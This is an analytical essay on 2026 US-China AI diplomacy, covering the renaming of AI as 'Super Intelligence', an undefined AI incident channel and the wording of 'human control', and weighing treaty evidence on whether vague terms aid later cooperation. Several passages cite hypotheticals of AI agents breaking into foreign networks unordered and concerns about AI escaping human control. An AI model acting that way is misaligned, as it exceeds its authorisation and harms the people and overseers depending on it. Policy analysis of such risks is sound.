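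Fudan University (2026), whose centre for AI governance advises on Chinese policy, wrote that the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. That is a fair assessment in that the two sides had decided to talk, but they had not yet agreed on which topics to discuss.

### Washington, September 2026: one sentence with two names

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump posted that AI, which he now called "Super Intelligence (SI)", would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said China took the same position, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

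The Chinese readout, by contrast, quotes Xi as proposing that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which "must be kept under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). According to the readout, Trump also told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so China's was then the only official account of what Trump said about AI at the meeting.

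The White House published the US list of results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its list about ten hours later, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and on the website of the State Council, China's cabinet. AI is the seventh item on that list. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese sentences on AI, which match almost word for word.

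| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
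| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences are so similar that the two governments almost certainly negotiated a common text and then each inserted its own name for the technology. The Chinese-language wording is consistent with this, as China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) calls the talks the *Zhong-Mei rengong zhineng duihua* (China-US artificial intelligence dialogue), using the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

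The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" three times in the relevant item. Guo was still saying "AI" on 28 September. Xi may have agreed politely in conversation, or the White House may have overstated what he said. The episode resembles the 1979 communiqué with the roles reversed, since in the American text China accepts a term that Chinese officials don't use.

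### Whether the new name changes the scope

For now, the difference is in the name. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order adopts an existing legal definition of AI. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter meets that definition, so under American law an "SI incident" could involve ordinary software.

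The technology industry uses "superintelligence" (usually one word) much more narrowly, to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A Chinese official who reads "SI incidents" in that sense would conclude that Washington wanted a channel for systems that may not exist yet. To avoid that misunderstanding, the official would have to look up the order's definition.

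The definition could also change. The order directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition of SI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he had 60 days, which ended on 28 November. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the old definition on 6 December and mentioned no replacement. She found that the State and Energy Departments were using both terms, sometimes in the same document. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicts that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier model that has reached or nearly reached superintelligence.

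If Kratsios proposed a definition like Lieu's and the executive branch adopted it, the two September texts would no longer match, even though neither government had changed its wording. China would have agreed to a channel for incidents involving any AI, but the United States only to one for incidents involving the most advanced systems. Careful negotiators would attach a definition to the term, or at least the date of the definition they had in mind.

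### What counts as an incident

The word "incident" already causes more trouble than "SI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the American fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has said what each side would tell the other. The Chinese word is *shijian*, which can mean almost any event. China's 2007 rules on industrial disasters use a narrower word, *shigu* (accident). The Chinese wording could therefore cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

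Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the technology site Huxiu, the Chinese writer Wang Zhiyuan (2026) thinks the main unresolved question is who decides when a threat is serious enough to require an alert. If each country sets its own threshold, either can stay silent and still claim to have kept its word. Beijing will probably refuse if Washington sets the threshold for both. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone.

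Wang describes a near miss that shows how hard the question is. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of it.

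The case would qualify as an "SI incident" under the American legal definition, since a chatbot is a machine-based system that makes predictions. It is less clear whether the incident threatened national security, and if so, whose. An American official could see it as an embarrassing mistake by American analysts that harmed nobody, and decide in good faith that there was nothing to report. A Chinese official could reasonably object that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of false information generated by a chatbot, and that this was exactly what the channel was for.

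Wang points out that negotiators met in New York two days after CNN's report and that the channel appeared in both lists within a week, though neither government has linked these events to the report. The timing suggests a link, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold AI talks. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A mistaken boarding might be handled under that memorandum instead, and the published texts do not specify which incidents each channel would cover.

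### What each side thinks the dialogue is for

The two governments disagree about whether their dialogue should contribute to global governance of AI. For the United States, Kratsios accepted dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In Beijing, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China therefore presents the bilateral talks as a contribution to global governance.

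Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) records a foreign reporter asking Guo whether China was changing its position. The reporter said China had long favoured a broad approach, with ethical principles and procedures to keep AI under human control, while Washington wanted something limited to AI security and alerts between particular parties. The reporter added that the new mechanism seemed closer to the American idea. Guo restated the role of the UN and China's willingness to talk to Washington. He did not say whether the reporter had described the mechanism correctly.

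China's foreign and commerce ministries describe the AI dialogue differently. The foreign ministry ties it to strategic stability. The commerce ministry reported that the first dialogue took place within the trade talks, at their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent's Treasury has led for the United States. Trade officials have the advantage of already knowing each other and being able to meet often. But they are also used to exchanging concessions, and one side might start to treat a safety warning as something to trade for a tariff cut.

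### Shenzhen, November 2026: "guardrails" and "major" military actions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In September he had named the Justice Department as America's guardrail, and his administration has since issued guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI. "Joint guardrails" could therefore mean that each country prosecutes its own offenders. It could also mean common limits on what companies build, but that would be a sharp change for Trump, who was rejecting global regulation at the time of the meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

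Xinhua's Russian readout of the meeting between Xi and Trump, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should step up coordination, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses "the two sides agreed" for a plan to build a more stable relationship. Official Chinese drafters are careful to distinguish what Xi says the countries should do from what the two sides agreed, so "always under human control" is better evidence of Chinese policy than of an agreement with the United States.

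Bessent gave a third version in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that both presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contains such an agreement.

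Bessent's formulas differ widely in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of route and a warship's split-second defence. "Major military actions" would exclude most such decisions, but nobody has said what makes an action major. The test could be the number of deaths, the kind of target or the risk of escalation, and each would cover different actions. A limit on launching an operation also need not apply to anything after the launch, when autonomous weapons make most of their decisions.

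He also used "involved", which is weaker than "control". In the cargo ship case, people were involved at every step. An analyst asked the question, officers ordered the mission and pilots took off. The table applies the leaders' wordings to that case and two others. Except for the Lima entries, its answers are inferences, since neither government has explained how it would apply its words.

| Wording | Boarding a ship on a chatbot's false report | Ship's missile defence that a sailor can stop | AI that warns of a nuclear attack |
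|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed if a person decides how to respond |
| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" | Allowed, since people gave the orders | Allowed if the chance to stop it counts as involvement | Allowed if people judge the warning |
| Bessent: no autonomy for "major military actions" | Allowed | Probably allowed, as a defensive action | Allowed, since a warning is not an action |
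| Xi: AI always under human control | Probably allowed, since people could overrule the report | Allowed, going by China's 2022 paper on weapons | Unclear |

None of the wordings clearly forbids any of the three uses. They all address machines that act without people, but the cargo ship incident nearly became a crisis because people acted on an AI report. A rule about the quality of evidence would have been more relevant, such as one requiring an officer to check an AI report against an independent source before ordering an attack.

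The understanding may have some value. If Bessent's account is accurate, an American president who has refused almost every limit on AI accepted one in principle, in talks with the country he most wants to beat. But the account rests on Bessent's memory of a conversation, given in an interview where he was presenting the trip's achievements. Chinese confirmation of the word "major" would be much stronger evidence. The same month, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

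### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

In their September texts, both governments promised another exchange on AI by the end of November, and Wang said it would take place in Shenzhen. The presidents discussed AI there, but by early December neither government seemed to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, with named delegations or an agenda. The American wording, an "exchange", is loose enough that the presidents' conversation might satisfy it, and China's is only slightly tighter. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

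Even less is public about the channel the two governments agreed to create. In September Wang described it as still a concept and noted that China had not clearly accepted the idea of a hotline. Neither government has since published a contact point, a list of reportable incidents or a report of the channel's use, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

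### Security threats and technological competition

China's state broadcaster has demanded that the two countries separate genuine security threats from technological competition. Bessent made a similar distinction in November, saying that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Cai had warned in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. At the September summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other".

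The two governments disagree about which actions are security matters and which are commercial rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Washington calls the controls a security measure, while Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had kept chip controls off the agenda in September. In the same month, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs. Chinese officials could call the alleged copying ordinary commercial rivalry and refuse to discuss it in a channel meant for threats.

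Beijing could also use the distinction to avoid awkward questions. Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He thus combined a security threat with a policy of winning the race. If Washington reported through the channel that criminals had used a Chinese open-weight model against American hospitals, Beijing could reply that Washington was trying to discredit a successful competitor.

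The United States could use the line the same way. In May, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability. China might want to know about such models before their release, since Chinese networks are at risk. The United States could answer that an unreleased model is a company's trade secret and that asking about it is industrial espionage. Neither answer would be absurd, because a model that can break into computers is both a dangerous tool and a valuable product.

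Defining the scope of cooperation by event instead of by technology would be clearer. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS suggests narrow areas where both sides clearly share the risk, such as a malfunctioning AI system that the other side mistakes for a deliberate attack. A warning such as "this intrusion is our agent, we did not order it and we are shutting it down" discloses little about how the agent works. The two governments could exchange such warnings without agreeing on chips or copying.

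### Whose control the leaders mean

These texts never name who exercises "human control". It could be a person in the military chain of command, the state, the company that developed the system, or humanity as a whole. Published evidence supports each reading, but does not always show that a leader meant it.

| Who is in control | What is documented | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A person taking a military decision | The Lima readouts concern a decision on nuclear weapons; Bessent spoke of "a human being involved" | That Xi's broader phrase includes the same requirement |
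| The state | Chinese rules require control over AI content and weapons knowledge; Trump called the Justice Department the guardrail | That either president means state control when he talks of guardrails or human control |
| The developer | American bills and state laws refer to developers losing control of their systems | That any of the leaders' statements relies on this meaning |
| Humanity as a whole | China's safety framework warns of AI escaping human control; Xi wants AI to serve the progress of humanity | That Xi's phrase refers mainly to runaway AI |

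The military reading is best supported for Lima, where the sentence specifies the decision. For Xi's sentences in Washington and Shenzhen, a combination of readings is most likely. They are not limited to military uses, and the September one immediately follows a remark about misuse and abuse, which suggests control over what users do as well as what systems do. China Economic Net, a state news site, uses a slogan that translates as "controlled by people, serving people". The Chinese word for "people" in the slogan, *ren*, does not specify which people.

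Suppose an American criminal tells an AI agent to break into a Chinese bank, and it does. Whether this is a "loss of control" depends on whose control counts, as it does when terrorists use an open-weight model. An American official could truthfully say that a person controlled the agent throughout, and a Chinese official could reply that the authorities did not.

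## The argument that vague terms help later cooperation

Washington and Beijing have not explained whose control they mean by "human control", and a defender of constructive ambiguity would not press them to. Rivals who insist on a definition may end up with no agreement, the defender would argue, while rivals who sign an open text have something to build on. This argument has four premises:

- The parties cannot agree on a precise text now.
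- Signing a vague text changes something real, for instance by opening a channel, giving officials a mandate or establishing a shared vocabulary.
- Those changes make it cheaper to agree on precise wording later.
- In the meantime, the vague text does no more harm than having no text.

The argument depends on all four premises. A vague text is a missed opportunity if governments could have agreed on a precise one, and signing it is a mistake for any side it leaves worse off than before. Most of the evidence comes from treaties on the environment, human rights and trade, because governments have concluded hundreds of them and scholars can compare the results.

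### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) proposed a theory of how people cooperate without settling their deepest disagreements. He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on modest reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Two judges might both rule that the police needed a warrant to search a flat, although one cares about privacy and the other about restraining officials.

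His later essay *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also describes the reverse pattern, in which the makers of a constitution can agree on an abstract formula such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about what it protects.

Most international statements on AI resemble constitutions in that the parties agree on a general principle but not on how it applies. Governments endorse "human control", for example, and disagree about whether a given drone is under it. But courts usually turn a constitution's general terms into rules case by case, and nobody does that for a summit readout, so the comparison supports vague AI declarations less than it seems to.

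*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, but to two groups of experts rather than rival states. One group works on problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and the other on dangers from much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas wanted the groups to cooperate on practical policies despite their disagreements. For example, both might support testing models before release, each for its own reasons.

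*Bridging the Gap* calls the method a "stopgap", suited to cases where people need to act soon and are not close to agreeing on principles. A carelessly worded agreement may contain no policy at all. The paper's example is "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which anyone can endorse because it requires nothing in particular.

Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on precisely worded commitments while leaving the reasons for them open, which is nearly the opposite of a vague declaration. For instance, the United States and China could promise to warn each other within an hour if an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company's network in the other. The United States might agree in order to avoid escalation and China in order to protect its grid, and neither would have to define "loss of control".

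### Whether precision drives countries away

Political scientists describe a dilemma between depth and participation, in which treaties that demand more tend to attract fewer members. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, summarise two large studies that support this. Bernauer and colleagues compared 211 global environmental treaties and found that fewer countries ratified those with precise obligations. Clear provisions on monitoring and enforcement did not have this effect, perhaps because governments did not expect anyone to use them. Spilker and Koubi, in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, examined the decisions of 160 countries on 220 agreements between 1950 and 2000. They found that countries were also less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, defined as those with at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement,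 and a procedure for settling disputes.

There is good reason to expect this, because precise duties cost more to carry out, breaches of them are easier to see, and everyone can work out who gains and who loses from them.

The economists Kassab and Zaki think the effect depends on who is negotiating. In their model, each government knows how well its own administration can turn a policy into lower emissions, while the others can only guess. A treaty's standard rises with the number of members, so a capable country has a reason to join a precise treaty: its membership raises the standard for everyone else. Precision attracts members if most of the negotiating countries are capable, but deters them if capacities are spread evenly or many countries are weak. In the published version, Kassab and Zaki (2025) conclude that the dilemma arises only when capacities are very uneven or many countries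 have little capacity.

Their data are much less convincing than their model. They scored five agreements on ozone and climate from 0 to 2 on each of six features, including numerical targets, monitoring and sanctions, and reported that countries were less likely to ratify vague agreements. But to get a figure for each country, they multiplied an agreement's vagueness by 1 if the country had ratified it and by 0 if it had not, so the variable meant to explain ratification already includes it. One of their regressions accounts for 98.6% of the variation in whether countries ratify, which is implausibly high for real politics. They used the same variable to find that vague agreements go with higher carbon dioxide emissions, and that link is statistically significant in only one of two regressions. The studies of 211 and 220 treaties are better evidence of what usually happens, and the model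 is a plausible account of the exceptions.

The United States and China both have capable administrations, so under this model lack of capacity should not lead them to avoid precise terms. But the model assumes that every country gains equally from cooperation and leaves out rivalry. Two capable governments may still reject a precise text because each fears it would keep its promise while the other broke theirs.

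The more important objection for AI is that negotiators often assume a precise text is impossible without trying to write one. In 1967 the Security Council received clearer drafts before it adopted Resolution 242. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether American officials in Lima even proposed their more precise wording on nuclear weapons.

### What a signature changes

In Kassab and Zaki's model, vague words achieve very little by themselves. After joining a treaty, a country of average capacity makes this much effort to cut emissions:

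effort = (1 − γ) × effort alone + γ × cooperative effort, where γ = ar ÷ (1 + ar)

Here *a* is the precision of the treaty, from 0 to 1, and *r* is the weight the government gives to its reputation abroad compared with what its voters want. Suppose ten countries join, and each would make 1 unit of effort if it acted alone. The cooperative effort is then 10 units, because each country takes the benefit to all ten into account. If *r* is 1, the results are as follows.

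| Precision of the treaty (*a*) | γ | Effort by each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5.5 |

Under a completely vague treaty, every government does what it would have done anyway, because nobody can show that it broke its commitments. Even a completely precise treaty closes only half the gap unless governments care more about their reputations.

The model ends once governments have carried out the treaty, so it can't capture anything that a vague treaty leads to later. A defender of ambiguity would say that the benefit comes later, from the institutions that governments create alongside the wording. The evidence from AI diplomacy is mixed. The Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds does not appear in the next summit's statement, and the US-China channel for AI incidents has no published contact point. The talks on autonomous weapons produced a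 shared definition of the weapon, but only after twelve years.

### Ozone: thirty months from Vienna to Montreal

The best example of a vague text leading to a precise one is the effort to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985, governments promised to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the layer. They set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that scientists had suspected since 1974 of damaging the ozone layer.

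The negotiators had tried and failed to agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were not close to reaching. Each side's proposal would have cost the other side's industry more. So they signed the general convention and, in a separate resolution, asked the UN Environment Programme to prepare a protocol on CFCs, to be adopted in 1987 if possible.

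They met that deadline with the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then to halve it by the end of the century. Governments tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992. The version that Kassab and Zaki quote limits consumption to 25% of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996.

But the convention was far from the only cause. In May 1985, two months after it was signed in Vienna, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible when delegates met in Montreal, but the discovery alarmed the public. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. American producers already faced rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. The protocol also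 restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

The Vienna Convention probably saved governments time more than it made them willing to act. When the alarming news came, they already had a forum, a mandate and a date for negotiations. Without these, they might still have agreed on limits, but they would have had to spend part of those thirty months arranging to negotiate.

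### Climate: twenty-three years from "dangerous" to two degrees

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments set the aim of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not specify how much warming was dangerous. Science alone could not settle that, just as it cannot settle what counts as "catastrophic" harm from AI.

The first attempt at precision was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries accepted numerical limits on their emissions. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no limit, so the protocol did not bind the two largest emitters. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments agreed to hold the rise in average temperature to "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C.

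Again, much else had changed. European ministers had backed a 2°C limit since 1996, and small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C because rising seas threatened them. Scientific assessments had made the risks clearer, and solar and wind power had become much cheaper. In November 2014, the United States and China had jointly announced national targets. The convention provided an annual conference, a secretariat and a reporting system, which let negotiators try again after Kyoto and the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009.

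The figure in the Paris Agreement also achieves less than it appears to, because it makes the common aim measurable but leaves each country's duty open. Each government sets its own pledge, so the figure binds no country to a particular cut. The pledge must reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but Morgan and Taylor report in *COP30* that ten years later there was still little guidance on what that meant.

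Kassab and Zaki's scores show the difference between the two sequences. The totals here add up their six features, so the maximum is 12.

| Agreement | Year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 1985 | 4 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 10 |
| UN climate convention | 1992 | 4 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 10 |
| Paris Agreement | 2015 | 5 |

The ozone agreements became more precise and stayed that way, but the climate agreements became precise, lost the United States, and then became nearly as vague as they were at the start. These two cases are also weak evidence of what usually happens, because people remember them for their measurable results.

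### Whether the disagreement fades

In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong propose a test for whether vagueness was a sensible bargain or an empty gesture. If states chose vague wording to bridge a disagreement, treaties on the subject should become more precise as the disagreement fades.

The death penalty fits this pattern. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not explicitly ban it. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights restricts it, a 1983 European protocol abolishes it in peacetime, and a 1989 UN protocol abolishes it entirely, except for states that reserve the right to use it in war. Koremenos and Hong call such evidence anecdotal. The protocols are also optional. They set precise rules for countries that had turned against the death penalty but did not bring in the others, and neither the United States nor China has joined the 1989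 protocol.

Koremenos and Hong also looked at reservations, the statements by which a state opts out of part of a treaty when it joins. Twenty-five states have withdrawn reservations to the convention on discrimination against women, while one of the 37 reservations to the convention on racial discrimination has been withdrawn. Many of those 37 concern a ban on racist propaganda, which conflicts with guarantees of free speech in the constitutions of the United States and other countries, and continued discussion alone does not make that kind of disagreement go away.

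The disputes over AI include both kinds. Experts may well come to agree on what "loss of control" means as they see more incidents, because much of the present confusion comes from a lack of evidence. It is hard to imagine them coming to agree in the same way on whether a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is out of control.

### Patents: each country writes its own definition

Sometimes each government defines a vague term for itself. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), in force since 1995, requires members to protect patents but accepts that they may need "appropriate measures" to prevent the "abuse" of patents. The negotiators defined neither term because the United States insisted on including patents and poorer countries feared the cost.

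That cost became obvious during the HIV epidemic. In early 2001, a year's treatment with a combination of patented drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient. A government can reduce such prices with a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a drug without the patent owner's consent. Argentina defined "abuse" to include anti-competitive practices, while Brazil included failure to use a patent. The United States challenged both countries in 2000, and the parties settled both disputes before a panel could rule on what the words meant.

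*Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity* (Park and Konken, 2022) examines how other governments used the same freedom. It uses a statistical method to estimate how quickly countries wrote specific grounds for compulsory licences into their laws between 2000 and 2012. Democracies where fewer patients could get HIV drugs added public benefit as a ground sooner. Countries that depended more on foreign drug companies were quicker to allow licences for patents that the owners were not using. Governments facing pressure at home had defined an open international term more precisely in their own laws.

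Defenders of ambiguity can cite the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). Its vague terms allowed over a hundred countries to sign, and then gave poor countries room to act in an emergency. In 2001, WTO members partly clarified the text by declaring together that it should not prevent them from protecting public health.

But the case also shows how vagueness can make it harder to agree on a precise definition later. Park and Konken point out that rich and poor countries both had reason to avoid a ruling, because it might have fixed a meaning that neither side could accept. Once patients and companies rely on a national definition, a government that accepts a different one has to take something away from them. The same could happen with AI. California's law already defines catastrophic risk, China's regulators have their own framework, and Washington is working on a legal definition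 of "super intelligence". The longer companies spend adapting to these definitions, the harder it will be to negotiate a common one.

### The harm done while waiting

Koremenos and Hong give the clearest account of when a vague treaty is harmless. They used a random sample of 234 international agreements, in which trained coders had rated the main provisions from very vague to very precise. These provisions were at least somewhat vague in 39% of human rights agreements, 30% of environmental agreements, 19% of security agreements and 2% of economic agreements.

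They explain this by what the parties need from each other. In some cases, states want different versions of a rule but do not need to follow the same one. Suppose a treaty bans child labour without defining a child, and one country protects everyone under 18 while another protects only those under 15. The first country would like the second to do more, but both prefer this treaty to none. In other cases, a mismatch is worse than no agreement. If a treaty required two superpowers only to "reduce ballistic weapons", one might give up half its missiles and the other a handful. Both would have complied, but the one that gave up more would have preferred no treaty.

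The data fit this explanation. The odds of an agreement being more precise were roughly six times as high when the parties had to match each other's actions as when they disagreed but did not have to match. Once Koremenos and Hong accounted for this and the number of parties, human rights treaties were no longer significantly vaguer than others. One weakness is that coders had to infer what kind of problem the parties had faced from each agreement and its background. Different coders rated precision, which reduces but does not remove the risk of circular reasoning.

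Some promises about AI resemble the ban on child labour. If both governments promise to stop models from helping terrorists make biological weapons, and China guards against more cases than the United States does, both countries are still safer than before. A promise to limit the power of new models is closer to arms control, because the country that took a vague limit more seriously could fall behind. A channel for reporting incidents is somewhere in between. Every warning helps, but if one side has a higher threshold for reporting, the other may mistake its silence for concealment.

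A vague promise might also do harm by being insincere. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, tested whether governments use ambiguity to exaggerate what they will do under the Paris Agreement. They coded 20 features of each country's first pledge, such as which gases it covers and whether it depends on foreign aid. They measured each pledge's ambition by how much the world would warm if every country made a similar effort. This warming ranged from 1.2°C to over 5.1°C.

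Across 148 countries, ambiguous pledges were less ambitious than precise ones. Each additional point of ambiguity was associated with a pledge about 0.07°C weaker. The association was small and statistically significant on only one of the three measures of ambiguity. In a very democratic country, a point of ambiguity was associated with an estimated 0.16°C less ambition, compared with almost no difference in a very autocratic one.

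Tørstad and Wiborg attribute this to caution. A government that does not know how far it can cut emissions, and that fears criticism if it falls short, will promise less than it expects to achieve. If it thinks it can cut 30%, give or take 2 points, it can safely promise 28%. If the margin is 15 points, it can safely promise only 15%. In an experiment with 766 people in five democracies, they found that the public cares whether promises are kept. Raising the chance that a climate agreement would meet its target from 20% to 50% made people 25 percentage points more likely to choose it. Raising the promised cuts from 20% to 40% added only 6 points.

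They distinguish this kind of uncertainty from deliberate obfuscation, which is similar to distinguishing an immature concept from constructive ambiguity. Their data show only the total, so they inferred caution and did not observe it directly.

This partly supports the case for vague texts, because the ambiguous pledges do not seem to be inflated and modest promises are easier to keep. *The Ambition Trap* (2025) warns that very ambitious climate pledges could lead to widespread failure and damage the whole agreement's credibility. But Tørstad and Wiborg also suggest that ambiguity leads some governments to promise less than they otherwise would. A government that cannot predict the results of its AI safety tests has the same reason to promise little.

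Delay also does harm. Between 1992 and 2015, while governments worked out what "dangerous" meant, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half. Even at the much faster pace of the ozone talks, the United States and China would not turn their statements of September 2026 into a measurable rule until March 2029. At the pace of the climate talks, they would not do so until 2049.

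### What the odds would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, that a vague text has an 80% chance of being signed and a precise one has a 15% chance. If *x* is the chance that governments later make a signed vague text precise, then starting with the vague text leads to a precise rule with probability 0.8*x*. This equals 0.15 when *x* is about 19%, so above that threshold, the vague text is more likely to lead to a precise rule.

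This is a low bar, but it depends on a rule in ten years being as good as a rule today. If the harm done in between makes the later rule worth only 70% as much, the break-even chance rises to 27%.

The simple version also assumes that negotiators who fail to agree on a precise text never try again. If they can try once more later, with the same 15% chance, the precise route is worth 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.15 × 0.7), or about 0.24. The vague text then needs a 43% chance of becoming precise to match that. The second attempt might well have worse odds, since whatever blocked the first may still be there, and this would lower the 43% threshold.

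Finally, a vague text may do some good or harm of its own. The last two rows of the table each add one such effect, set at a tenth of the value of an early precise rule.

| Assumptions | Chance of later precision needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Signature odds only | 19% |
| A later rule is worth 70% of an early one | 27% |
| The same, and negotiators can retry the precise text once | 43% |
| The same, and a vague text does harm if it stays vague | 50% |
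| As in the third row, but signing a vague text brings a benefit, such as a working channel | 28% |

None of the studies estimates how often vague texts become precise, so nobody can say whether a 19% or a 50% chance is realistic. The chance probably varies widely between subjects like ozone, where a few companies could switch to other chemicals, and subjects like autonomous weapons, where powerful armies want to keep the weapons they have.

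The example also treats the two texts as alternatives, but negotiators can often propose the precise text first and fall back on the vague one if it fails. In the example, this is better than starting with the vague text, whatever the chance of later precision, as long as the failed attempt doesn't make the vague text less likely to be signed. If the chance of later precision is 50%, it is still better even if the failure cuts the vague text's chance of signature from 80% to 45%. A public failure at a summit might reduce that chance further, but a private one, among officials or in a Track 2 dialogue, would probably reduce it much less.

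## The argument that vague terms fail when commitments take effect

The case for vague terms depends on what happens after the signing. Critics expect trouble in that period, because a negotiator can leave a word open but an official who has to act on it cannot. Suppose an American duty officer learns at night that an American company's AI agent has broken into the computers of a Chinese port. The two governments have announced a channel for AI incidents without defining "incident", so the officer must decide whether this is one. The critics' argument has four premises:

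- Carrying out a commitment forces someone to choose a reading.
- The readings differ in cases that matter.
- No body that both sides trust can choose between them.
- Discovering the gap at that point costs more than having had no text.

Defenders of vague texts can answer each of these objections. Governments sometimes avoid a disputed word without settling its meaning, as Egypt and Israel did in 1979 when they named a border line. Two readings of a term may also agree on every case that comes up. Any reading of "human control", for example, rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Rivals who would never accept a judge may accept a standing committee that meets in private and looks for practical answers. A text that leads to a quarrel is worse than no text only if the parties would have done better without it, which critics seldom try to show.

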